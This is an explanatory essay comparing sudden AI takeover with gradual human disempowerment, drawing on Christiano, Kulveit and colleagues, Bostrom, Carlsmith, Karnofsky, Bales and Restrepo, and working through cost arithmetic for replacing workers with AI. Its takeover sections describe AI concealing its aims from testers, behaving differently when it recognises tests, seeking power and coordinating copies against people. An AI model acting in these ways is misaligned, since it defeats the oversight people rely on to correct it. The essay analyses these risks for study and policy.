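# How capable AI must be for humans to lose control gradually

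## Two ways of losing control to AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence for policymakers, defines "loss of control" as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only at extreme cost, or not at all. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this concern in the early decades of computing. Experts disagree widely about how likely it is. Some consider human extinction a plausible result, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would detect dangerous behaviour first.

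The first way humans could lose control is a sudden takeover, in which AI systems gain control within a short time by acting against people who are trying to stop them. This would require highly capable systems. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) assumes systems that outperform the best humans at some of the tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion.

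In the other family, people lose control gradually, without anyone seizing it. Firms, ministries and households pass work and decisions to AI because it costs less or works faster, and over the years people's influence over the economy, culture and the state shrinks, perhaps for good. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of the same review, distinguishes "active" from "passive" loss of control. Passive loss occurs when important decisions go to systems too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to oversee meaningfully.

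Most research so far concerns active loss of control, as the 2025 edition acknowledged. The 2026 edition covers passive loss of control only briefly, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) covers only the active kind. The argument that humans could lose control gradually therefore relies more on economics and historical analogy than on experiments with AI systems.

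The two ways of losing control differ in whether any AI has to work against people. An AI that does must be good enough to beat them while they resist, whereas one that doesn't only has to be good enough that people keep choosing it. The second requirement could be much lower than the first, or of a different kind.

### Two accounts of the slow route

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an early statement of the slow version in *What failure looks like* (2019). He starts from the fact that developers train AI by trial and error against something they can measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. Helping Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice is harder to do this way, because no quick test shows whether he ended up with the kind of society he wants. Machine learning makes people far better at the first sort of task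 than at the second, and Christiano expects the gap to widen.

Christiano then follows the gap through a few institutions. Police forces drive down complaints and raise the public's sense of security, eventually by hiding their failures and suppressing the complaints. Companies maximise profit, eventually by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors still "own" their shares, but their advisers manipulate them into believing that their money has changed something. For a while people notice such problems and patch the measures. When the patching becomes too hard for human reasoning, they hand it over to systems trained on yet another measure. People do get richer for a time, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". The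 second half of his essay describes a bang, in which AI systems seek influence for themselves and a rapid breakdown follows once people could no longer recover from many of them failing together.

Six years later, in *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) started with institutions instead. They released the paper in January and published a version, *Position* (2025), at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. Their first example is a cup of coffee. Anyone with a little money in a rich country can reliably buy one because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas help supply it, mostly out of self-interest. The customer has the money mainly because she, too, does work that somebody will pay for. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of US GDP at about 60%, stable for over a century, and consumer spending at about 70%.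 Because people do most of the producing and buying, the economy can serve them without anyone intending it to.

Economies, states and cultures tend to serve people because they depend on people's work and participation. This is called implicit alignment. States are perhaps the clearest case. Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave them reasons to pay for schools and extend political rights. Even a dictatorship has to staff its security services with people, who sometimes refuse orders. Culture depends on people in a cruder way, in that an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them.

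The argument as a whole has six claims:

1. Economies, governments and similar large systems broadly deliver what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. Two things keep them that way: deliberate acts such as voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought. People underrate the reliance because they have never seen a society without it.
3. As the reliance shrinks, both of these weaken, and the results drift away from what people want.
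4. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people. AI may follow those rewards more effectively than humans did.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one spreads. A company can turn money into favourable regulation, and the regulation into more money.
6. If several systems drift together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the worst case unable to keep themselves alive.

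The first two claims describe the world so far and are fairly easy to accept. The GDP figures are weaker evidence than they seem, though, because they measure who gets paid and who spends, not who decides. A pensioner can buy coffee without working, so an obvious remedy is to tax the AI and pay everyone. Kulveit and colleagues answer that this only shifts the burden to the state, which would have to make the economy serve people just when it no longer depends on their taxes.

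The argument depends most on the third claim, and the evidence for that claim is an analogy. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens, and Kulveit told CBS News, in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, that such states tend to be authoritarian for this reason. Norway is an exception, but it had democratic institutions before it had oil. Nobody knows whether institutions built while governments depended on their citizens would survive the end of that dependence. The sixth claim requires the most capable AI, since the later stages the paper describes assume AI that does far more than replace workers cheaply.

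The two accounts overlap (the fourth claim is close to Christiano's point about measurable targets), but they identify different causes. Christiano's essay describes what happens if researchers fail at "intent alignment", which is getting AI to try to do what its operators want. If everyone had AI that did try, most of his slow scenario would not happen. Kulveit and colleagues think the drift could continue even while each system follows the goals its users gave it, because the problem is what firms and governments have reason to do once they no longer need people. Their scenario also requires less capable AI at the start, since employers only have to prefer paying for it over paying people, while Christiano's requires AI whose strategies humans can't understand.

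Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that writers on the slow route have barely considered whether people would notice and stop it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he complains that their scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. Society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas the history of technology is full of movements, conflicts and reversals. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but mainly to explain why it would fail: companies that profit from AI can spend the profits on lobbying and persuasion, and those who refuse to use AI lose to those who use it. Jedlička has a point that the story is too smooth. His objection also bears on how capable the AI must be. Where people resist, a slightly cheaper machine may not be enough, and its advantage has to be large enough that refusing it does them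 serious harm.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

How bad the slow outcome would be depends on which of two conditions people end up in. In *relative* disempowerment, they stay well off but their share of influence shrinks. GDP grows quickly, and people live on investments, government payments or a basic income, while AI systems make more and more economic decisions. Elections continue, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the cultural side with the Indigenous peoples of North America. Many of their artists have better tools and a wider audience than ever, but their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

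In *absolute* disempowerment, people can no longer meet even their basic needs, although the economy around them looks rich. This happens through ordinary competition for scarce resources. If AI-run businesses can make more from land, energy and raw materials than people can, they bid up prices until people can't afford necessities. Some goods, such as online entertainment, might stay very cheap because they mostly need computation.

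Kulveit and colleagues worry about the relative kind because people who have lost their influence can't correct the culture's course if it later turns against them, though they grant that a culture made mostly by AI is not obviously bad in itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and permanently lack any realistic means to restore it. A society that had very little influence over its AI systems in one decade but won it back in the next would not be permanently disempowered.

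Neither condition requires society to collapse, unlike in another account of gradual risk. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" risks with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks and economic disruption weaken society until a modest shock causes a permanent collapse. In the relative version of gradual disempowerment, everything may keep working very well.

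### Ability, aims and permission

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes between an AI system's capabilities (what it can do), its propensity (what it aims at) and its deployment environment (what people allow it to do). Arguments about AI risk often conflate the three. The deployment environment covers how important the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access and which actions it is authorized to take.

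Suppose a bank uses AI to assess loan applications. The system's ability is how well it judges borrowers compared with a loan officer. Its aims determine whether it favours sound loans or loans that make the quarterly figures look good, and its training may have shaped those aims in ways the bank never intended. The bank decides whether the system only recommends loans or also releases the money. A high score on a test of credit assessment is evidence only of ability. The bank might let a highly capable system only make recommendations, or let a mediocre one lend millions because loan officers cost too much.

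In the *Report*'s analysis, a takeover requires an AI that can undermine human control, tends to do so, and has the opportunity. When control is lost gradually, the AI's aims can be harmless, or only mildly off, as in Christiano's police forces. People willingly provide the opportunity by granting the AI permissions, one contract or software update at a time. Ability still matters, but mainly because it gives people a reason to grant those permissions. Being able to deceive overseers or copy itself to another server, which worries researchers who study takeover, doesn't make an AI more useful as a loan officer.

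### What "superhuman" can mean

The word "superhuman" is also ambiguous, with at least four meanings. It can mean that an AI is better than the best people at one task, or at nearly all tasks, which is what most writers mean by superintelligence. It can also describe an AI that is no better than the best people but works much faster, or one that is no better but far outnumbers them, since a company can run thousands of copies for the price of the computing, whereas each human expert takes years to train.

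Being better than people at one task has never been enough for a machine to displace them in general. Pocket calculators beat everyone at arithmetic, but people still had to know what to calculate. Popular accounts of gradual disempowerment tend to assume AI that is better at everything. In an example from CBS News, the owner of a hammer factory must replace his staff with robots that work faster, cost far less and never make mistakes. But he would still be under pressure to replace them if the robots made some mistakes, because most of his customers want the cheapest hammer.

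Kulveit and colleagues are not entirely consistent about how capable AI must be. They usually call it "competitive", but they also describe it as a superior substitute for human thought across many activities, and Jedlička reads them as describing AI more capable than human experts in many fields. The best support for the weaker reading, that AI need only be competitive, comes from culture. In early 2025 people were already using AI widely for stories, songs and pictures because it was cheap and could tailor its output to each person, even though it could not always match the best human work.

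An invented case illustrates the weaker reading. A maker of kitchen appliances pays a translator 400 euros to put a manual into Polish, and she delivers it in three days. An AI system produces a stiffer version in a minute for less than a euro, and a proofreader charges 40 euros to fix the worst sentences. The company takes the second offer. The translator is still better at translating than the AI, and the AI could not do most of the other jobs in the building, so it isn't superhuman in either of the first two senses. But it is faster, and it can produce twenty other language versions the same afternoon. The translator lost the work to a proofreader using AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will usually compete against human-AI teams before they compete against AI working alone.

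Students who see what happened to her may choose another subject, and employers may stop training beginners. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment, and it can start before the AI is good enough to do the whole job. If the company wants a human translator again in fifteen years, it may struggle to find one.

The translator has lost a customer and perhaps a career, but she can still vote and look for other work, as weavers did before her. Losses like hers would amount to disempowerment only if they spread across most of the work people do, no new jobs appeared, and AI took over many of the decisions as well as the tasks. It is easy to see how a cheap and merely adequate system could take over translating the manual, but much less clear that such systems could bring about this wider change.

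## What a sudden takeover would require

People who worry about a sudden takeover have in mind an AI system with four abilities beyond those needed for routine work such as writing adequate manuals in Polish. It can make long plans and carry them out. It can work out its own strategic position, for instance that people might switch it off or that more money would help it. It can conceal its aims from the people who test and supervise it. And it has enough technical, persuasive or military power to win when people resist.

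Concealment is on the list because people correct the failures they can see. If a weak system misbehaves, people will probably catch it, and its developers can then fix or scrap it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith calls such failures warning shots and expects fewer of them as AI gets better at predicting which misbehaviour people would catch. Models may already have a rudimentary version of this skill, though one far short of what hiding a plan for years would take. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they increasingly recognise some tests as tests and behave differently in them.

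### Bostrom's superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sets the highest requirement, in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to his chapter on takeover, lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take over the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. In hacking, for example, a system would have to outdo all the world's security staff working together with whatever tools they use, not just the best living hacker.

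In Bostrom's scenario, researchers build an AI that gradually becomes useful for improving itself. Once it does most of the improving, its intelligence rises rapidly and it acquires whichever of the six superpowers it still lacks. It then plans in secret while appearing friendly, and finally acts in the open. Because its skill at AI research produces all the other abilities, the scenario requires fairly little capability at the beginning but an enormous amount by the end.

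Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, objected in a review of Bostrom's book that a large gain in intelligence needn't bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their extraordinary physical power. Davis replies that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Perhaps a superintelligence would be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. Carlsmith similarly notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but the fate of mice has never depended on them. Unlike an elephant, a superintelligence could use human science and technology from its first day. Even so, anyone who argues that it would win has to explain how it would turn intelligence into power.

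### Carlsmith's weaker assumptions

Carlsmith's argument requires AI that is superhuman at some tasks that bring power, but not superintelligence. The AI must also meet two other conditions. The first is "agentic planning", which means it makes and executes plans towards an objective, using a model of the world. The second is "strategic awareness", which means the model is broad enough to represent what would follow from gaining power over people. DeepMind's AlphaGo plans its moves, but it lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board. A chatbot that writes a good business plan on request doesn't meet the conditions either, unless it writes the plan to further an objective of its own.

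Several smaller systems working together could meet the conditions. Carlsmith also doesn't assume that AI improves explosively or that a single system comes to dominate. Many AIs with different aims could compete for power, and humans would still lose control if they kept none of it.

Carlsmith describes these conditions as closer to necessary than sufficient for takeover. Some systems that meet them might not threaten anybody, even in aggregate, and he doubts that any threshold is both necessary and sufficient. His argument also requires that such AI becomes feasible by 2070, that people have strong incentives to build it, and that building a safe version is much harder than building one that merely looks attractive to deploy. Some of the deployed systems must then seek power in unintended ways, doing perhaps a trillion dollars of damage, and this must grow until nearly everyone has lost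 power permanently. That outcome must also be a catastrophe. In 2021 Carlsmith put the probability of all this at roughly 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He calls the estimate subjective and highly unstable.

Opposition matters most when an AI tries to go from causing some damage to defeating humanity completely. Its chances depend on its opponents' abilities as well as its own, and by then people would probably have better defences than in 2021, including AI that behaves as intended. An AI that beats the best individual expert may still lose to the best organisations with the best equipment. It would also need things that take time and attract attention, such as laboratories and experiments for scientific research, and chip factories that cost billions of dollars. After a serious incident, governments might recall products, pass laws or agree on bans. Carlsmith mentions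 that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, and that people have largely refrained from cloning humans. He thinks such corrections could well be enough, though he wouldn't count on them.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adopts the *International AI Safety Report*'s judgement that AI still lacks the abilities needed for a loss of control, although evidence of them is growing. The latest edition of that report came out in February, so the judgement predates this year's newest models. The Consensus also singles out systems with frontier hacking abilities, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, for continuous monitoring.

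### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks AI could defeat humanity without being smarter than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he supposes that developers build a system that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. Training the system takes far more computing power than running it, so when training ends, the developer can use the same computers to run many copies.

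His estimate of how many copies relies on a report by Ajeya Cotra, who derived the computing needs of future AI partly from comparisons with the human brain. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. The rest is division:

- 10³⁰ operations ÷ 10¹⁴ operations per second = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time.
- A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so 10¹⁶ seconds is about 300 million years.
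- The computing that trained the system could therefore run one copy for 300 million years, or 300 million copies for one year each.

Karnofsky puts the world's working-age population at about 5 billion, so the copies would equal roughly 6% of it. They would outnumber the US armed forces, reserves included, by more than a hundred to one. These figures cover only the first year. The copies could research ways to run on less computing and earn money to rent more computers, which might bring their number into the billions.

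The number of copies is a ratio of two guesses, so if either is wrong by a factor of ten, the number is too. Karnofsky's figure for running a copy is about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. He says her central assumptions together would give an even larger population, but later than 2036, the date he has in mind.

The first-year figure now looks too high, because developers have since found that models give better answers if they compute for longer on each task. If this multiplies the computing per task by 100, the same chips can serve only a hundredth as many tasks at once, as Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would become 3 million, which is closer to the size of the US armed forces than to a continent's workforce. The first human-level systems might even cost more than the people they could replace. *Implications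 of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* argues that Karnofsky's scenario becomes much less plausible if the first such systems cost as much to run as OpenAI's o3 did in its high setting, about $3,000 per task.

But o3 is an old model, and computing is getting cheaper. Forethought estimates that the cost of training a GPT-4-level model has fallen about fourfold per year. If running costs fell at the same pace, it would take between three and four years to offset a hundredfold increase. So high running costs may only delay Karnofsky's scenario, though a delay of that length would give people time to study the first systems while there were still few of them.

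Karnofsky's argument makes the requirements for sudden and gradual loss of control more similar. Instead of the AI that surpasses civilisation in Bostrom's scenario, his requires AI about as capable as skilled office workers. Such AI could also replace many of those workers, and he expects people to create it in huge numbers and use it throughout the economy because doing so is profitable. As people bought more of it, they would lose jobs and influence while adding to the population of AIs that could later overpower them.

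Karnofsky's scenario still requires more capable AI than the translator's case does. His AI must handle practically all remote work, while the system that took the translator's job could do very little else in her building. The copies must also act together against people. Karnofsky assumes this at the outset, supposing that "for some weird reason" humans keep designing AIs that coordinate to overthrow them. He considers the objection that AI in many different hands would create a balance of power, and answers that the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans are what matter. This comparison puts all the AIs on one side. If half of them kept working for their users, 150 million copies would be defending people. Karnofsky's arithmetic can't show whether large numbers of agents would combine in this way, which remains uncertain.

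### Which powers people would lose

The usual argument for AI takeover is that AI will seek power because power is useful for almost any goal, and that people will lose power as a result. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) thinks this argument switches between two meanings of "power". "Power-to" is the ability to do a wide range of things. "Power-over" is the ability to get somebody else to do what they otherwise wouldn't. A researcher who gets rich by curing cancer gains power-to, but so do the patients, who are healthy again. Money, computers and technology give an AI power-to without necessarily leaving anybody else with less. Power-over always involves another person, though it can be benign, as when a basketball coach sets the training with the team's consent.

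Bales then describes three ways in which people could lose power:

- *Domination*: AI has illegitimate power over people.
- *Incapacitation*: people can no longer secure food, shelter, relationships and the other parts of a decent life.
- *Disenfranchisement*: people no longer influence where civilisation as a whole is going.

People could suffer one of these without the others. Bales imagines AI systems that leave most of the Earth's resources to humans and build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Humans might then live very well but have no say in most of what happens. That would be an extreme case of relative disempowerment, while incapacitation is close to absolute disempowerment.

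An AI must be strong enough to control people, but if it is too strong, it gains nothing from their labour and their resistance doesn't threaten it, so it has little reason to control them. Bales calls the range between these two levels a "Goldilocks zone" and isn't sure that it exists. Force would also have to work better for the AI than trade. Paying people for their work is often safer than attacking them, since they might fight back with whatever AI they still control.

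An AI could incapacitate people without controlling them, by taking the resources they need to survive. It wouldn't have to be in the Goldilocks zone to do this, but it would need very broad goals. For example, a system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, forever, might have a use for the world's farmland, while one whose goal is to advise on a single share purchase in the next minute has none.

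Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require AI to become extremely powerful, and he considers the arguments that it will become that powerful speculative. But his conclusion applies to AI that actively seizes power. He leaves aside the possibility that AI might make the world too complex for people to understand and shape, and the possibility that many systems with modest goals could together incapacitate or disenfranchise people without any of them aiming to. Both would be forms of gradual disempowerment, so his argument does not show that this also requires extremely powerful AI.

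### Opposed and invited transfers of power

To take over suddenly, an AI would need to be good enough at every ability the takeover depends on, because people would look for its weaknesses. An AI that designs brilliant weapons but can't keep a secret would probably lose, since somebody would find out and stop it.

Customers work around an AI's weaknesses. If an AI writes good discharge letters but makes dangerous mistakes about drug doses, a hospital can give it the letters and leave the doses to a pharmacist. The AI then takes over some of the hospital's work years before it could run a ward. Control can pass to AI gradually in this way wherever AI is already good enough, and the people whose work it takes over do not have to agree, as long as their employers do.

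An AI may be able to improve its weakest ability. Bostrom's AI uses its research skill to acquire the abilities it lacks, and other AIs might buy what they need. Human opposition can also weaken. Carlsmith imagines that scientists breed chimpanzees more intelligent than humans and keep them in a laboratory. The chimpanzees can design vaccines and win elections for whoever employs them. People who refuse their help fall behind, so the chimpanzees gradually gain considerable influence, which some of them may later use to seize more. One of Bales's conditions for radical disempowerment is likewise that humans voluntarily hand substantial power to AI. People might therefore give away much of what they would need to resist a takeover before it began.

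Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that AI which seeks no power is much less dangerous. Such a system can do harm, but it won't resist when people try to stop it, so he finds it hard to see why they would fail to notice the problem and correct it in time. This is a serious objection to the slow route, because that route begins with people's consent, which they can withdraw. But the objection assumes that only the AI would stand in their way. A company that can't compete without its AI has a strong reason to resist giving it up, even if the AI has none. Carlsmith's own comparison with climate change lends some support to this reply. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and a consensus began to form in the 1980s, yet decades later the problem was still getting worse, even though carbon dioxide can't resist efforts to cut emissions.

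## Cost: when AI is cheaper than a person

The appliance maker dropped its translator because about 41 euros now bought an acceptable Polish manual. Nearly all of that money went to the proofreader. It is easy to forget her and compare the price of an AI's answer with a person's wage, but an employer has to pay for more than the answer. Somebody must check it, and somebody must do the work again if it is no good. The figure that matters is the total cost of one acceptable result:

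total cost = running cost + checking cost + (failure rate × cost of having a person redo the task)

Suppose an insurer pays a clerk $50 to write up a claim. An AI system can draft the same claim for $2, and a reviewer charges $8 to check the draft. The reviewer approves 70% of the drafts, and the clerk redoes the rest from scratch.

- Running and checking cost $2 + $8 = $10 for every claim.
- Redoing the failures costs 30% × $50 = $15 per claim on average.
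- The total is $25, against $50 for the clerk alone.

So the AI halves the insurer's costs although it fails almost a third of the time. It would stay cheaper than a person until it failed 80% of the time, when $10 plus the failure rate times $50 equals $50. In general, the break-even success rate is the cost of running the AI and checking its work divided by the cost of the person, here $10/$50, or 20%. If checking a draft took $45 of an expert's time, the AI would have to succeed 94% of the time to break even.

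An AI that only just passes the 20% threshold replaces hardly anybody. Of every $50 the insurer then spends, $8 goes to the reviewer and $40 to the clerk. At 70% success, the insurer spends $25 and people receive $23 of it, less than half of the $50 they used to get. The clerk's share drops from $50 to $15. Lower prices might lead customers to order more, but they would have to order slightly more than twice as much to restore the total paid to people, which is possible for translations but unlikely for insurance claims.

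The formula assumes that the reviewer catches every bad draft. If she misses one in ten, 3% of claims go out wrong, and the AI stops being cheaper than the clerk once the average mistake costs the insurer more than about $880. In other kinds of work, a mistake can cost far less, like a clumsy sentence in a manual, or far more, like a wrong drug dose. But the formula also assumes that the clerk never makes mistakes, which biases the comparison in her favor.

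Her $50 also includes costs beyond her take-home pay. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human work comes with income tax, social security contributions, minimum wages and safety standards, while AI has few equivalent costs. If the AI cost $45 in total, it might get the work only because of these added costs.

### If AI is better at everything

The principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo developed to explain trade between countries, suggests that people could still find paid work even if AI becomes better than them at every task. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin describe a popular version of this argument in which people are to AI as ants are to people. AI might still gain from trading with people, because the resources it uses for small jobs aren't available for better ones.

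For example, suppose a rack of computer chips can either do $100 worth of engineering or process 20 invoices in an hour. A person can process four invoices in an hour and can't do the engineering. The rack is five times as fast at invoices, but processing four would take it twelve minutes, in which it could have done $20 worth of engineering. An employer therefore gains by hiring the person at any wage below $20 an hour.

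This depends on computing power being scarce. If racks stood idle, processing the invoices would cost little more than the electricity. Even when racks are scarce, no one will pay the person more than the $20 that makes her worth hiring. If better software lets the rack process 200 invoices an hour, it can do her four in just over a minute, and the most she can earn drops to $2, which is too little to live on even though she still has a comparative advantage in invoices.

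Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, turns this into a model of the whole economy. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and a member of an economic advisory council at Anthropic. He makes four main assumptions:

1. AI eventually becomes able to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing. This includes physical work, which computers do by controlling machines. It also includes social work such as therapy, where he assumes that enough computing can make up for the missing human touch.
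2. Within any one task, people and computers are interchangeable. The work done equals human labour plus computing divided by α, where α is the computing needed to replace one unit of human labour.
3. The total amount of computing is limited at any moment but grows without bound.
4. Markets are competitive. They put people and computers wherever they add most to output, and they pay each what it adds.

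Restrepo then separates essential work, such as producing food and energy, from work that an economy can keep growing without expanding, such as crafts or hospitality. He argues that AI ends up in all essential work, though people may work alongside it. If people kept all the farming, for example, the supply of food would stay roughly fixed while everything that AI made kept growing. Farm work would become more and more valuable until it was worth using computers for that as well. Ricardo's principle therefore doesn't mean that some essential work will be left to people alone. People may keep some of the non-essential work to themselves, but only while their wages stay below the cost of automating it.

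The resulting limit on wages is simple:

highest possible wage = A × C

C is the computing needed to replace a person in the most computationally demanding work her skills allow, and A is the value of what one more unit of computing can produce. In the invoice example, C is twelve minutes on the rack and A is $100 an hour, so C times A is $20. In Restrepo's model, both numbers eventually settle at fixed levels above zero, so wages stop growing, while total output keeps growing with the amount of computing. Labour's share of income therefore shrinks towards zero.

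Today's economy is a long way from that limit. Restrepo estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations per second, and one human brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of the computers. But tasks such as processing an invoice don't require copying a whole brain, so in many jobs computers could become abundant much sooner than this comparison implies. In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, argued that the data centres under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

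Restrepo also argues that workers' total wages never fall below what they earned before AI. If 1% of workers, with a typical mix of skills, moved to a zone without AI, they would produce what they used to produce. A competitive economy already has everyone where they add most to output, so the move couldn't increase it. These workers must therefore already add at least as much as they would in the zone, and their wages reflect that.

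The proof works only if computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. People in the zone would also need farmland and energy, and they would have to outbid AI-run businesses for them. Restrepo acknowledges the problem but thinks it is limited, because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He also argues that the combined total of wages and income from land and other scarce resources would still rise. But a tenant who lives on her wages could become poorer even as that total rose.

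The total does not protect any particular trade either. If computing is scarce, AI takes over tasks gradually and workers have time to move to other work. If computing is plentiful but the software is missing, a breakthrough can let AI take over a task at once. When AI learns the last task that only a particular group of workers could do, their wages drop suddenly to the limit.

Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz raised a similar concern in 2018. According to Kulveit and colleagues, they argued that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move into more complex work, whereas AI could compete with people across nearly all cognitive work. They call this "worker-replacing technological change". Their argument assumes that machines can do the full range of cognitive tasks, while Restrepo's assumption also includes physical work. It explains why the limit on wages could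 matter so much. When a machine could only weave, its cost limited only what weavers earned, and a weaver could learn another job. If AI can also do the office job she moves to, its cost limits her pay there too.

Both arguments are about AI that can do far more than write up insurance claims. In *Discussion*, their response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) emphasise that his predictions concern a world with artificial general intelligence and abundant computing. A cheap system that is good at one job can hold down wages in that job, but that doesn't make Restrepo's model apply to the whole economy.

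### How fast prices are falling

AI companies usually charge by the token, a chunk of text a few letters long. According to Stanford figures in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, a million tokens from a model as good as GPT-3.5 cost $20 in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* also reports that the price per token for equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

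A lower price per token doesn't always make a task cheaper, though, because newer models often "reason" at length before they answer. If a token costs half as much but the model uses four times as many, the task costs twice as much. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore multiplied each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used to complete a whole test. The paper covered science, mathematics and programming tests from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value when they appeared, the price of a given score fell about five- to tenfold per year. Across all models, the fall was only a little more than half as large.

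They also found that running the *best* models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because those models were larger and reasoned for longer. Since older abilities get cheaper while the newest get more expensive, the slow route benefits more than the sudden one, at least for a while. The appliance maker only needs a passable manual, so a cheaper version of an old model is enough, whereas an AI trying to defeat human opposition would probably need to use the newest abilities on a large scale.

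Epoch AI's latest estimate shows an even faster fall. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the lowest price of reaching a given score fell 13-fold per year on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In early 2025, one of OpenAI's o3 models needed about $0.30 per question to reach a certain score on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question. The price falls fastest when a level of performance is new, by 75-fold per year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. A customer would have to keep switching to whichever model was cheapest to get these savings, and the researchers acknowledge that real customers don't, according to *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a report on their work by the Portuguese technology site Pplware. They also warn that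 companies may train models specifically for the tests, and that a good score isn't the same as useful work.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds that the price per token, adjusted for each model's capability, fell much more slowly, by about 40% per year between January 2025 and July 2026. This estimate covers the whole range of models on sale, not just the cheapest at each capability level. The figure varies from roughly 29% to 59% depending on the statistical method. Half of the fall came in two months, when cheap new models entered the market, and the price did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

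Part of the gap between 40% and 13-fold must come from whether the researchers tracked average or cheapest models. But that choice can't explain all of it, because even the cheapest of the more capable models in Zhu's data became only 37% to 57% cheaper per year. The periods, the tests and the treatment of token use also differ, and nobody has yet reconciled the figures.

The cost formula uses the price per completed task, for which the evidence is weakest. Zhu calculated the yearly change in this price in three ways. One suggests a fall of 38% and the other two suggest rises of 36% and 120%, but all three are so uncertain that the price could be rising or falling. The main problem is that Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all the earlier months. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's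 lowest prices, so they can't refute its 13-fold estimate. The test-based figures from Epoch AI and from Gundlach and colleagues are the best available guide to the price of completed tasks, but they probably overstate how much an ordinary firm would save.

This disagreement matters more for some tasks than for others. In the insurance example, running the AI costs only $2, so making it free would lower the total from $25 to $23, while raising the success rate from 70% to 90% would save $10. But suppose the AI works for hours on each claim and costs $60 to run. If checking and failures cost the same as before, the total is $83, and the insurer keeps its clerk. The table shows the position one year later, assuming that each rate applies to the whole task.

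| Fall in running cost over the year | Running cost | Total cost | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye) | $5 | $28 | AI |
| Fivefold (Gundlach and colleagues, lower figure) | $12 | $35 | AI |
| 40% (Zhu, per token) | $36 | $59 | Clerk |
| None | $60 | $83 | Clerk |

At Zhu's rate, the AI would become cheaper than a person a year later. If the price per task isn't falling, the AI will need to become more reliable or easier to check before it is cheaper.

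None of these price estimates includes the cost of checking and redoing the work. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article made this objection and expected the price of trustworthy work to fall much more slowly. Another, the economist Nils Lehr, asked whether prices are low partly because investors are covering the AI companies' losses. If so, some of the saving could disappear once those investors want a return, but probably not all of it. Any company can download and run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Gundlach and colleagues used the prices of such models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, to estimate that better algorithms cut the price of a given level of performance by about two-thirds each year.

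### Cheap work and human influence

Restrepo argues that the economy would collapse if half of all people stopped working today, but that in the world he models, "we would not be missed." People in that world could earn more in total than they do now and still have lost the power that comes from being needed, which is close to relative disempowerment.

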